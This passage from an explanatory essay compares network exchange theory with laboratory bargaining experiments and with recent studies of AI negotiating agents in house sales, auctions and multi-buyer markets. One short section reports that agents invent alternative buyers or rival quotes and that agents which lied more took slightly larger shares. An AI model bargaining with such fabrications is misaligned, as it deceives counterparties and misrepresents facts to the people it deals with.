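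Emanuelson compared predictions with results for twelve relations in the eight networks, all of which were weak-power networks. GPI-R's predictions were statistically indistinguishable from the observed averages in eight of the twelve relations, and GPI-RD's in only three. The unweighted average error across the twelve was about 0.45 points for GPI-R and about 1.1 for GPI-RD, compared with 1.6 for a prediction of 12 points for everyone.

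GPI-R did worst in a network where some actors could make two deals per round. It predicted 13.3 points for them, but they averaged 15.29. Emanuelson points out that if those actors trade with each other first, they leave two separate strong-power networks, which the model was never meant to cover. So a completed deal can change the kind of network everyone else is bargaining in.

Emanuelson also checked whether having more links in itself raises earnings. Three of the networks had pairs of positions that were both certain of a deal but differed in how many links they had relative to their partners. The better-linked position earned significantly more in only one of the three. Strong positions also did not earn more in early periods, as they might have if people were at first impressed by the number of links and only later understood the network.

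### Right order, wrong size

Two of Emanuelson's networks, the four-actor line and the stem, show how equi-dependence could rank near the bottom even though it correctly predicts which positions have the advantage. The table gives the strong actor's points, out of 24, when it trades with a partner who has no one else to trade with.

| Strong position | Equal split | GPI-R | GPI-RD | Balanced outcome | Observed average |
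|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the four-actor line | 12 | 13.5 | 14.5 | 16 | 13.58 |
| Centre of the stem | 12 | 14.4 | 15.6 | 18 | 14.41 |

The balanced outcome correctly predicts that both positions will earn more than half, and that the centre of the stem will earn more than a middle actor in the line. But its errors of 2.4 and 3.6 points are larger than the errors of 1.6 and 2.4 points from predicting an equal split regardless of position.

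In the line, the balanced outcome gives the middle actor 4 points more than an equal split, but people in that position got 1.58 more. In the stem, it gives the central actor 6 points more, but people in that position got 2.41 more. In both cases, the strong actor got about 40 percent of the predicted advantage.

If people in every network obtained a similar fraction of the predicted advantage, every prediction would be too extreme, but the order of the positions would stay the same. The order depends only on who has the better alternatives, while the size of the advantage also depends on how hard people press those alternatives when they bargain. Equity concerns and commitment both make people press less hard. Two networks are too few to establish that the fraction is constant, and there is no theoretical reason for it to be 40 percent.

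The ranking is also reliable only on average. In the four-actor line, the middle actors' earnings had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across 32 periods, more than their average advantage of 1.6. A middle actor could easily get less than half for a whole period.

Equi-dependence's ninth place is therefore evidence that people in weak-power networks don't divide the surplus equally, but it doesn't count against Emerson's more basic claim that the less dependent partner does better. Yamagishi and Cook found in 1993 that people in strong-power positions did gain more, as equi-dependence predicts.

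### Adding one link to a market

In *Bargaining and Network Structure* (2005), the economists Charness, Corominas-Bosch and Frechette tested a related theory on buyers and sellers. They recruited 105 people in Barcelona for 15 sessions of seven. Every session started with two separate markets. In one, two sellers competed for one buyer. The other had two sellers and two buyers, with either all four possible links between them or only three.

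A buyer and seller who agreed at once had 2,500 pesetas to divide, about $18 at the time. Sellers made the first offers, and each buyer could accept one. If a pair failed to agree, the buyers made offers to divide 2,400 pesetas, then the sellers made offers to divide 2,300, and so on for up to five or six rounds. Anyone without a deal got 200 pesetas. After each bargaining period, people changed positions at random within their own market. At the end, the researchers picked one period at random and paid everyone what they had earned in it.

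After four periods, Charness and colleagues added a single link between the two markets and ran six more periods. In some sessions the link joined the small market's only buyer to a seller in the larger market. This link should change nothing, because the buyer already has two sellers who will accept almost any price, and the new seller can get about half from someone else.

In the other sessions, the link joined one of the small market's two sellers to a buyer in the larger market. This created a single market with four sellers and three buyers, so one seller had to miss out. That seller should undercut a neighbouring seller, who should undercut the next, until every seller gets only 200 pesetas and every buyer gets 2,300. The two sellers in the larger market should lose most of their earnings, although neither has gained or lost a link.

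The table gives average earnings in pesetas, from deals reached in the first round of offers. The predictions are for the periods after the researchers added the link.

| Who | Harmless link: before → after | Predicted | Link that should matter: before → after | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small market's buyer | 1,510 → 1,950 | 2,300 | 1,470 → 1,570 | 2,300 |
| Small market's sellers | 600 → 380 | 200 | 620 → 860 | 200 |
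| Larger market's buyers | 1,210 → 1,220 | 1,200 | 1,230 → 1,450 | 2,300 |
| Larger market's sellers | 1,240 → 1,280 | 1,300 | 1,220 → 790 | 200 |

The theory was best at predicting how many deals would take place. People completed three quarters of the 447 possible deals in the first round and 437 by the end, collecting 96 percent of the available money.

The theory also predicted the direction of the changes in the larger market well. The harmless link left earnings there almost unchanged, while the other link reduced sellers' earnings there by about a third. The two kinds of link had clearly different effects on earnings in both markets, with a p-value of 0.002 for each comparison even when Charness and colleagues counted each session as a single observation.

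The theory predicted the size of payoffs poorly. Charness and colleagues tested eleven specific payoff predictions, and their data rejected nine. The other two were for positions where the theory predicts a nearly equal split. The theory also predicted that the larger market's buyers would gain 1,100 pesetas after the link that affected their payoffs was added, but they gained about 220.

The theory predicted that the small market's sellers would stay at the bottom after one of them got a new link, but their average earnings rose from 620 to 860 pesetas. Earlier bargaining may explain the rise. Charness and colleagues found strong evidence that the share people were willing to accept depended on what others in the same position had publicly received before. The larger market's buyers were used to getting about half, so a seller who could now reach one of them did not have to offer nearly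 everything. The theory doesn't account for past deals, so it predicts the new prices as if bargaining had just begun.

Some results moved closer to the prediction over time. In the sessions with the harmless link, the buyer in the small market took about 62 percent of the gain in the first four periods and about 83 percent in the last six. The sellers' earnings did not collapse immediately, and nobody took the entire gain within ten periods.

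Charness and colleagues were also surprised that earnings in the larger market differed depending on whether it had three links or four, since their theory predicts the same prices in both cases. Everyone earned about the same with four links, but with three, the two people who each had only one link earned about 1,110 pesetas, while the two with two links earned about 1,290. They suggest that having a single partner may make people feel nervous or weak.

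Network exchange theory offers another explanation, because two buyers and two sellers with three links form the four-actor line. The people with one link are at the ends, and they can be left out if the two in the middle trade with each other, which happened twice. Both the balanced outcome and GPI-R predict that the ends will earn less than the middle. The balanced outcome again exaggerates the gap, predicting 700 pesetas when the actual gap was about 180, or a quarter of that. In Emanuelson's version of the same line, the gap was 40 percent of the prediction, so the fraction changes with the bargaining rules or the participants.

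### What kind of bargaining the evidence covers

Emanuelson's networks and those of Charness and colleagues had three to seven people. Even predicting the outcome is hard in larger networks. GPI-R requires each actor's chance of getting a deal, and calculating those chances becomes so much harder as networks grow that, in 2005, Emanuelson put the practical limit at about 15 actors. Willer and two colleagues later proposed dividing large networks into smaller pieces that can be solved separately. Neuhofer and colleagues think this works only when the network has few links for its size.

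*The incidence of strong power in complex exchange networks* (2010) studies large networks theoretically. It finds that strong power is more likely when some actors have only one possible partner and when the network has no triangles, meaning that an actor's partners cannot trade with one another. A market in which buyers deal only with sellers never has triangles. Experiments with seven people can't show whether people in a market of several hundred would behave as the theory predicts.

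The experimenters also assigned people to positions at random. This made the experiments a better test of the theory, because skilful people could not gather in the good positions. If they do gather there in an ordinary market, as they may, high earnings in a central position could come from the position, the skill that won it, or both.

The sums were fixed too. In Emanuelson's experiments, both partners could see that a link was worth 24 points and only had to agree on how to split them. They didn't have to find out what a product was worth to the other side or worry that it would be faulty. The deals were also binding. When people instead do favours for each other without an agreed return, they use their power less, according to *Power, Trust, and Fairness* (2003).

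Finally, the theory assumes bargainers of about equal ability. Emanuelson quotes Willer's condition that partners settle at the point of equal resistance only if they are "undifferentiated actors" with full information. The experiments came close to meeting this condition by recruiting students, mostly from a single university at a time, and by moving them from one position to another. *A Behavioral Study of Bargaining in Social Networks*, by Chakraborty, Judd and colleagues, also examined differences between the players, alongside the effects of position. But when everyone takes a turn in every position, good and bad bargainers contribute equally to each position's average. Those averages can show what a position is worth to a typical student, but not how much better a bargainer would have to be to make up for a bad position.

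## Do AI agents turn better alternatives into better terms, or does the stronger model win?

People in laboratory experiments earned more in good positions because they and their partners reacted to the alternatives each had. The theory can predict how AI agents will fare only if they also react to their alternatives. At a minimum, an agent must refuse a deal worth less than its outside option. It must also ask for more when that option improves, and concede when it gets worse or when the agent keeps missing out on deals.

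An agent can meet the minimum and still gain nothing from a good position. In the data-set example, a deal creates a gain of $80. Suppose the supplier could earn $30 from another customer and the buyer has no other supplier. Nash's rule then gives the supplier $55, which is its $30 plus half of the remaining $50. But a supplier agent that only refuses to go below $30 might split the $80 equally and accept $40, as it would have without the other customer.

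### Leverage in a house sale

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents use their leverage when negotiating the price of a house. The seller asks $240,000 but will accept as little as $225,000, and the buyer can pay up to $235,000. Neither knows the other's limit. In an earlier experiment with the same house, people typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the two limits.

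Shah and colleagues had four small OpenAI models each play both buyer and seller 100 times. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically sold the house for $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole gain from the sale. The typical price was $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions to create six combinations of strength and weakness. A strong seller had a house in high demand, a serious buyer who had recently visited, and no reason to hurry. A weak seller wanted to get rid of the house during a recession. A strong buyer was an investor with several similar houses to choose from, while a weak buyer had young children, a wife who wanted to move immediately, and no other house in mind.

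The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars. Some agents also received a description of the house and the prices of similar houses.

| Agents | Strong seller | Weak buyer | Strong buyer | Weak seller | Both weak | Both strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected price | High | High | Low | Low | Middle | Middle |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with description | 232.5 | 233.8 | 230.0 | 232.5 | 233.8 | 230.0 |
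| GPT-4.1-mini, without | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, with description | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, without | 232.5 | 235.0 | 231.0 | 232.5 | 231.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with description | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, without | 225.0 | 225.0 | 227.5 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini, with description | 226.3 | 233.8 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
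| o4-mini, without | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

If the agents used their leverage, prices in the first two columns would be higher than in the next two. Averaging each pair of columns gives eight comparisons, two for each model, one with the description and one without. Prices were about $2,000 higher in two comparisons, as expected, and no different in four. In the other two, prices were lower. For o4-mini with the description, they were lower by about $5,000, half the range between the limits, and buyers paid the most they could afford when they had other houses to choose from.

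Shah and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignored leverage. The agents' bargaining supports this, since weak sellers still opened with very high prices and o4-mini's buyers made their sharpest concessions when they were in the stronger position.

The test has weaknesses, though. The limits stayed at $225,000 and $235,000 in every scenario. A buyer who could get an equally good house for $228,000 should refuse to pay more than that, but the instructions still allowed the strong buyer to pay $235,000. The agents may have followed the limits and treated the rest of the scenario as background. The scenarios also changed alternatives and time pressure together, so they can't show the effect of alternatives alone. The human data came from the neutral version of the sale, so we don't know how far people's prices would have moved in the other scenarios.

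### Newer models and explicit numbers

Newer models are much better at refusing deals worse than walking away. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 13 models negotiated cases adapted from business-school courses, including a price quote, a job offer and a licence. Each agent knew what it would get by walking away. Most models almost never accepted less than that, and even the worst, ERNIE-4.5, kept to its limit 95 percent of the time.

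These figures make AI agents look somewhat better than they are, because Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and dropped those that failed screening tests. One test was a negotiation where no deal could benefit both sides and the right move was to walk away. Their experiment also compares different models, so it doesn't show whether the same model gets better terms when its outside option improves.

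*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) comes closer to testing that. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a manufacturer and a retailer. The manufacturer can make a product for $30 a unit and the retailer can resell it for $60, but only the retailer knows whether demand will be high or low. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds.

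Liang and Xu varied patience, which affects how much an agent loses by refusing an offer. With each further round, a patient agent's profit kept 90 percent of its value, while the most impatient agents' profit kept only 40 percent. Both agents knew each other's rate. When the buyer was patient and the seller very impatient, game theory predicts that the buyer will get about 91 percent of the gain, and the AI buyers got 71 percent. When their patience was reversed, the prediction is about 13 percent, and the AI buyers got 40 percent.

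The agents turned a stronger bargaining position into better terms, but the buyer's share changed by only 31 percentage points, about 39 percent of the predicted 78. People in the four-actor line and the stem also got about 40 percent of the advantage that the balanced outcome predicts. The similar figures are probably a coincidence, because the games are so different, but in both cases the weaker side did better than theory predicts.

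The improvement over the house sale may come partly from how the researchers presented the leverage. In the house sale, an agent received a story about its own situation, while in the patience experiment both agents received the same explicit numbers. Patience affected the split even among the least capable group of models, which included GPT-4o-mini, one of the models that ignored leverage in the house sale.

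Capability made a clearer difference to whether models refused money-losing contracts. GPT-4o-mini agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 36 percent of its negotiations, although it was instructed to refuse. The three most capable models never did this when negotiating with copies of themselves.

Newer models therefore largely avoid the crudest failure, at least when they are given the relevant numbers. But patience differs from having an alternative partner, because a firm can make its agent more patient by changing a number in its instructions but can't create another supplier that way. Liang and Xu set every outside option to zero, so their results don't show what an agent would gain from having one.

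An agent can also invent an alternative. In the neutral house sale, o4-mini did so in 7 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for people. Zhu and colleagues found that agents generally lied more when price was the only issue. They suggest this is because claims about costs, urgency or rival quotes are hard to check. Across their cases, agents that lied more than their opponents also took a slightly larger share. An agent with only one potential trading partner can bargain as though it had two if that partner can't tell that the other is invented.

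### Competition among 22 traders

In a network, the pressure to concede comes from rivals. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith with AI agents as the traders. Each of the 11 buyers and 11 sellers had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25 and could make one deal per round. They traded in a double auction, where buyers post bids and sellers post offers that everyone can see, and anyone can accept the best one on the other side.

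In network exchange theory's terms, this market is an exchange network that links every buyer to every seller and follows the one-exchange rule. A link is worth the difference between the buyer's limit and the seller's. The stable price is exactly $2.00. If everyone traded at $2.10, for example, a seller with a limit of $2.00 would have no deal and could undercut the others. Five deals are enough to create all the possible gains, and a sixth, between a buyer and a seller who both have limits of $2.00, adds nothing.

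Smith's human traders came close to this outcome within five rounds, though none of them knew anyone else's limit. The AI agents did worse. The price spread in the table is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Deals, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Price spread, round 1 → round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8 → 3.5 | – |
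| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 72% |

The two larger models did worse than the small one. GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved on the best current offer by one cent at a time and refused to accept anything until the gap between the two sides had almost closed. Closing a $1 gap this way could take about a hundred offers, and all 22 agents shared only 300 turns per round. Many agents therefore missed deals they could have profited from. Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have produced more deals, but point out that a slow market is still worse.

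This result matters for strong-power networks, where prices become extreme because excluded actors offer more in the next round. If missing out had made the AI agents readier to deal, the number of deals should have risen over time. Instead, it fell from 2.6 in the first round to 2.2 in the fourth for GPT-5.4 agents, and from 5.4 to 3.3 for Gemini agents. This evidence is indirect, because Struski and colleagues didn't report how each agent behaved after an exclusion, but it gives little reason to expect AI agents to concede as people do.

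By contrast, *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reviews work on AI negotiators and reports that models bargaining with people tend to concede where a person would hold out. An agent that concedes too easily in a conversation may still be too stubborn in an auction, so a rule for how AI agents respond to pressure would have to account for the kind of market. Some agents also tend to accept the first proposal they receive, and when they do, they never use their alternatives.

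### What a better model is worth

The evidence that ability matters is more direct. Anthropic ran *Project Deal* as four simultaneous markets with the same 69 people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each agent was randomly assigned either Opus or the weaker Haiku 4.5. The interview that gave each agent its instructions took less than ten minutes.

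Because the weaker model was assigned at random, Anthropic could compare the same person's results, and the same item's price, under different models. Opus users made more deals (p = 0.001), sold at higher prices (p = 0.030) and bought at lower prices (p = 0.015), all differences that would be unlikely to arise by chance. An item was also about seven percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but the evidence for that is weaker (p = 0.057).

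Buyers represented by Haiku paid an estimated $2.45 more for the same item than buyers represented by Opus. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this $5.55 gap overstates the disadvantage of a weaker agent because the averages cover different goods.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 on average and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's when they ranked them without knowing which model had produced them. That difference could easily be due to chance. People who can't see the disadvantage have no reason to pay for a better agent, so the stronger model's advantage could last. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant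 effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

*Project Deal* isolates the effect of ability because no agent had better links than the others. All the agents in a market used the same channel and could deal with anyone there. Some goods must have attracted more buyers than others, giving their sellers better outside options. But the price estimates compare each item with itself, which removes most of that difference, so they don't measure the value of a good position.

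One result of the experiment suggests that ability and position are hard to separate. Opus asked $60 for a laboratory-grown ruby and sold it for $65 because several interested buyers bid the price up. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35. Opus may have got more because it was better at finding buyers or at setting them against one another. Anthropic notes that its price estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities. When agents look for their own partners, then, part of their apparent bargaining skill may be the ability to get into a better position.

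Ability also matters when there are only two parties. Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5 took 60 percent of the gain in a property sale against business students who had just completed a negotiation course. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students got 54 percent, but this was not significantly different from an equal split.

Liang and Xu measured the effects of model ability and patience in the same set of negotiations. When GPT-5.2 bought from the smaller GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 52 percent of the gain. When the models swapped roles, the buyer got 35 percent. Swapping the models therefore moved the split by 17 percentage points, while reversing the two sides' patience moved it by about 40.

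The stronger model doesn't always win, either. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was one of the three most capable models in the study, but when it sold to the other two it kept only 27 percent of the gain. When two copies of it negotiated, the buyer got 91 percent, so it seems to be weak at selling, which a ranking of models by general ability would not show.

### Could a strong model make up for a weak position?

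The formula that Zhu and colleagues use to rank models offers a way to compare the two effects. In simplified form, it predicts one side's share of the gain as

share = logistic(own skill − opponent's skill + advantage of speaking first + advantage of the role)

The logistic function converts any number into a share between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the number is 0. The last term measures any advantage built into a role in a particular case, whichever model plays it. In an exchange network, this term could instead measure the advantage of an actor's position.

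Adding terms inside this function multiplies the odds, which makes rough estimates easy. An agent that would get 60 percent in an equal position, as GPT-5 did against the students, has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. People at the end of the four-actor line got about 10.4 of the 24 points, or odds of about 0.77. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1.15, or a share of about 54 percent, so the better model would more than make up for the weaker position.

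If the same agent is in a strong-power network, in a position that would normally get it 10 percent, its share rises only to 14 percent, because its odds are 1.5 times one ninth, or one sixth. It may also have to concede more to avoid exclusion, and it earns nothing in a round without a deal.

These estimates assume that AI agents use their positions as much as people do and that the effects of skill and position add together. Nobody has tested either assumption. Still, the estimates suggest that ability could easily decide who gains in weak-power networks. They also suggest that position should outweigh ability in strong-power networks if excluded agents concede, though the double auction casts doubt on whether they will.

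### Capable agents that nobody buys from

An agent's abilities are worth nothing to others if they don't trade with it. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, describe a mathematical model in which this can happen to the most capable agents. A fixed amount of money circulates, and each agent decides what fraction to spend with each of the others and what fraction to spend on its own production. Whatever it spends becomes the seller's money in the next period. Agent j's long-run benefit per period is

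benefit(j) = x(j) × [P(1j)U(1j) + P(2j)U(2j) + …]

Here x(j) is agent j's long-run share of all money, P(ij) is the fraction it spends with agent i, and U(ij) is the benefit it gets from each dollar spent there. Buying from a good supplier increases the part in brackets. But x(j) falls if the supplier never spends money with agent j or with anyone who does.

In one example, agent 1 gets 9.8 units of benefit per dollar from agent 2 and 1 unit from agent 3. But agent 2 spends 1 percent of its money with agent 1, while agent 3 spends half. If agent 1 buys everything from agent 2, it ends up with about 2.8 percent of all the money and a benefit of 0.271 per period. If it buys from agent 3 instead, it ends up with about 27 percent and a slightly higher benefit of 0.274, so it chooses agent 3 despite the much lower benefit per dollar.

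That margin is very small, and agent 1 would switch if agent 2 offered 9.9 units per dollar. The stronger result concerns four agents, two of which give every buyer more per dollar than the other two can. The more capable pair therefore has no reason to buy from the weaker pair, and any money the weaker pair spent with the more capable pair would never come back. Cai and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium each pair trades only within itself, so the more capable agents contribute nothing to the less capable ones.

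The result depends on strong assumptions. Agents care only about the very long run and never change how they divide their spending. The benefit per dollar is fixed, so a less capable agent can't win customers by cutting its price, as it could in most markets. The model also leaves out bargaining, so it doesn't test Nash's rule or the balanced outcome. It does offer a reason why a very capable agent might lack customers, which comparing two agents' bargaining skill would never reveal.

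### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have put AI agents into the four-actor line, the stem or any other classic exchange network. Several studies come close in some respects.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) examines AI agents that try to agree on shared conventions in eight networks. In all eight, agents that lay on more of the shortest routes between others coordinated less successfully. Position affected results, but the agents had no gain to divide. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite power-dependence theory in *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system* and report that agents formed more stable two-way relationships when they depended on each other equally. The researchers measured how strong the relationships were, not who got better terms.

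The closest case is a test of an older theory by the sociologist George Homans, who in 1958 described social behaviour as an exchange in which people repeat what has rewarded them. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory with Large Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and Chen (2025) had three agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet trade three resources over ten rounds. Each agent received 15 units of its own resource per round. One unit alone was worth 1 point, a pair of different resources was worth 4, and a set of all three was worth 9, so everyone could gain by swapping. The agents negotiated, then simultaneously decided what to hand over, and they could break their promises.

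Wang and colleagues report that the agents behaved as Homans's theory predicts. Exchanges grew larger as earlier ones succeeded. Agents accepted 70 percent of proposals that offered a resource they were short of, but 23 percent of those that offered one they already had plenty of. After a small breach of promise, the wronged agent cut its later exchanges with the offender by a third, and after the worst breaches it almost stopped trading with it. Some of this reaction was built in, because the program kept a score of each agent's goodwill towards the others and lowered it after unfair exchanges.

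Emerson defined dependence by how much an actor wants what a partner has and by the actor's alternatives to that partner. The result on scarce resources concerns only the first. The experiment couldn't test the effect of alternatives, because each resource had only one regular source and every agent could trade with both of the others. A deal with one partner didn't rule out a deal with the other, so no agent risked exclusion. All three positions were the same, so the theory predicts no advantage for any of them.

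This game would become a version of the three-actor line if two of the agents had no link to each other and each agent could make only one deal per round. The agent in the middle should then be able to demand far more than its partners for the same resource, even though all three use the same model.

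## What changes when agents ration effort, compute and trust among partners?

In the three-actor line, the middle actor gets everything because it can switch partners without effort. Switching was almost that easy in laboratory bargaining, where students only had to send another offer by computer. An AI agent usually has to find the other partner, exchange messages with it and check its work. This uses tokens, the units of text a model's operator pays for, and the agent may have a limited number of them.

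### The price of leaving

Suppose a client agent needs one deal and can buy from either of two identical suppliers. A deal with either creates a gain of 1, and the client already uses the first supplier. If switching would not reduce that gain, this is the three-actor line again, so the client's outside option is 1 and the first supplier gets nothing.

Now suppose opening the second supplier would require searches, messages and tests that reduce the client's payoff by 0.2. The client's outside option falls to 0.8. The incumbent has no other customer, so the surplus is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and under Nash's rule each side gets half of it. The client gets 0.9 and the incumbent gets 0.1.

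In general, if leaving costs k, the incumbent keeps k/2. When k reaches 1, the second supplier is useless as an alternative, and the client and the incumbent split the gain equally, as an isolated pair would. The links are the same for every value of k, so a theorist who looked only at the network would always predict the same split.

The client loses 0.1 without ever spending the 0.2, like the buyer facing a switching cost in the data-set example. Once the client has opened the second supplier, its outside option returns to 1 and it saves 0.1 on every later deal, so opening the supplier is worthwhile if the client expects more than two further deals. But an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last would have to spend 0.2 every time to save 0.1, so it should stay with the incumbent.

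### Fewer usable alternatives than links

A fixed budget can remove alternatives. An agent that has seven messages and needs three to reach a deal with anyone can bargain seriously with only two partners, however many links it has. A budget can also change how links affect one another. If a firm sells copies of a data set and its agent can conduct only two negotiations a day, negotiating with one buyer uses up a slot that another buyer could have had, so the firm's positively connected links become negatively connected.

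*Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (2025) describes a market in which consumers first narrow the firms to a consideration set and then choose from it. The size of that set, not the size of the market, determines how strongly firms compete. If each assistant considers three of 300 restaurants, a restaurant competes with only two others for any customer whose assistant considers it. When consumers can't direct their search, a restaurant has a 1 percent chance of being one of the three, and it can't improve that chance.

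In *Magentic Marketplace*, longer lists of search results made customers worse off, whereas in exchange theory an extra alternative can't hurt the agent that has it. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of results that assistants received from three to 100, consumer welfare (the value of what customers got minus what they paid) fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models wrote to only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote to more businesses as the list grew, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better outcomes.

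Bansal and colleagues suggest that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill up an assistant's context (the text it can take into account at once) and make the first proposal it receives more likely to be a poor one. The models usually accepted the first proposal. These were 2025 models with a simple design, so the size of the effect may differ in newer ones.

### Seven messages for three buyers

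*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI sellers divide a limited number of messages among buyers. A seller has one product and three AI buyers, and can send up to seven messages, with at most three to any one buyer. No buyer sees what the seller writes to the others. The product has a public list price, and the seller has a private cost below it. One buyer can pay 40 to 55 percent of the list price, another 65 to 80 percent, and another 100 to 115 percent, but the seller doesn't know which is which. All three open with bids of 25 to 30 percent of the list price regardless of what they can afford, so the highest opening bid doesn't show which buyer can pay the most.

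The seller is in a strong position because the buyers have no other seller. In one case, the seller listed an item at $34.99 that cost it $18.75, and the most the three buyers would pay was $38.37, $25.83 and $17.64. The seller could get up to $25.83 from the second buyer, so Nash's rule sets the top buyer's price halfway between that and $38.37, at $32.10. To get that price, the seller first has to find out which buyer can pay it.

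Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, for this task and compared it with 12 other sellers. In the table, the share of the gain is the sale price minus cost, as a percentage of the list price minus cost, averaged over completed deals.

| Seller | Negotiations ending in a deal | Share of the gain | Buyers contacted | Deals made with the top buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 82.8% | 70.0% | 2.47 | 99.5% |
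| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 35.5% | 4.8% | 2.39 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 68.0% | 18.1% | 2.94 | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 65.3% | 11.5% | 1.74 | 42.9% |
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning | 63.8% | 12.8% | 2.20 | 48.4% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results to agents fixating on early high bids instead of finding out who could pay more. In one negotiation, the untrained Qwen model contacted only one buyer and sold for $19.00, 25 cents above cost, while another buyer could have paid $40.11. This explanation fits GPT-5.1 with high reasoning less well. It contacted nearly every buyer but sold to the top one only 38 percent of the time, little better than chance. Across the models, most of the deals that missed the top buyer went to the middle one. So an agent can reach all its alternatives and still fail to identify the best one, or fail to hold out for it.

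The model was trained by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each result and the model's parameters are adjusted towards behaviour that scores well. A deal scored the share of the gain, capped at 1. No deal scored 0, and selling below cost or breaking the rules scored −1. The model trained on 802 products and was then tested on 128 new ones.

The seller improved in stages. Over the first 12 updates, it almost stopped selling below cost, which it had been doing in about a quarter of negotiations. By the 30th, it was closing more deals, but it contacted fewer buyers and still sold at close to cost. After that, it started using early messages to test all the buyers, and its prices and its success in finding the top buyer rose together. With the $34.99 product, it asked each buyer in turn for the full list price, saw whose bid went up, and sold to the top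 buyer for $32.50. That is 40 cents above the price Nash's rule gives, though a single case could be a coincidence.

These skills only partly carried over when Liu and colleagues changed the market. They raised the number of buyers to five and messages to nine, drew budgets at random, mixed different versions of the buyer model, and let buyers choose their own opening bids. The trained seller kept 77 percent of the gain per deal, compared with 42 percent for GPT-5.1 with high reasoning, but it closed only 71 percent of negotiations, compared with 95 percent for GPT-5.1. Its average score was 0.54 to GPT-5.1's 0.40, a much smaller lead than the 0.58 to 0.12 in the original test.

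The lead shrank partly because the highest opening bid now came from the richest buyer 63.7 percent of the time, so a seller could do fairly well just by following that bid. All the buyers came from a single training run of one model, so this is a limited test of how the seller would do against people or unfamiliar agents.

Every seller in the original test had the same strong position, but their shares ranged from about 5 to 70 percent depending on how well they used their alternatives. General ability didn't determine how well they did this, since a 30-billion-parameter model trained for the task beat the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6.

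### Trust that grows with use

Agents that trade repeatedly can save effort by returning to partners who have served them well. Skyrms and Pemantle's *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* analyses a simple form of this habit. An agent's probability of visiting another is proportional to the weight it gives that agent. All weights start at 1, every visit is equally rewarding, and each visit adds 1 to the visitor's weight for the agent visited.

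For a client with two identical suppliers, A and B, the weights are units of trust. Each supplier is equally likely to get the first deal. If A gets it, A has two units of trust to B's one, so A's chance of getting the next deal is 2/3. The chance that A gets both deals is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that B gets both is also 1/3, as is the chance that they get one each.

The pattern continues. Any particular order of a deals with A and b deals with B has probability a! b!/(a + b + 1)!, and there are (a + b)!/(a! b!) such orders. Multiplying the two gives

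P(a deals with A and b with B) = 1/(a + b + 1)

After 100 deals, then, A is as likely to have had 3 of them as 50 or 97. In the long run, A's share of the trade is equally likely to settle at any value between 0 and 1. One supplier ends up with over three quarters of the trade in half of all runs, and with over 90 percent in a fifth of them.

Network exchange theory treats the two suppliers as equals, and they do have the same quality and links. Luck in the first few deals separates them. The supplier that gets the first deal has a three in four chance of ending up with most of the trade. The balanced outcome does not explain this advantage, which is in the number of deals.

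With more than two suppliers, every way of dividing the trade is also equally likely. When Skyrms and Pemantle simulated ten agents, the visiting probabilities settled within a few hundred rounds, but to a different pattern in each run. In one run, an agent made more than half its visits to a single other agent.

### Exploring, forgetting and charging more

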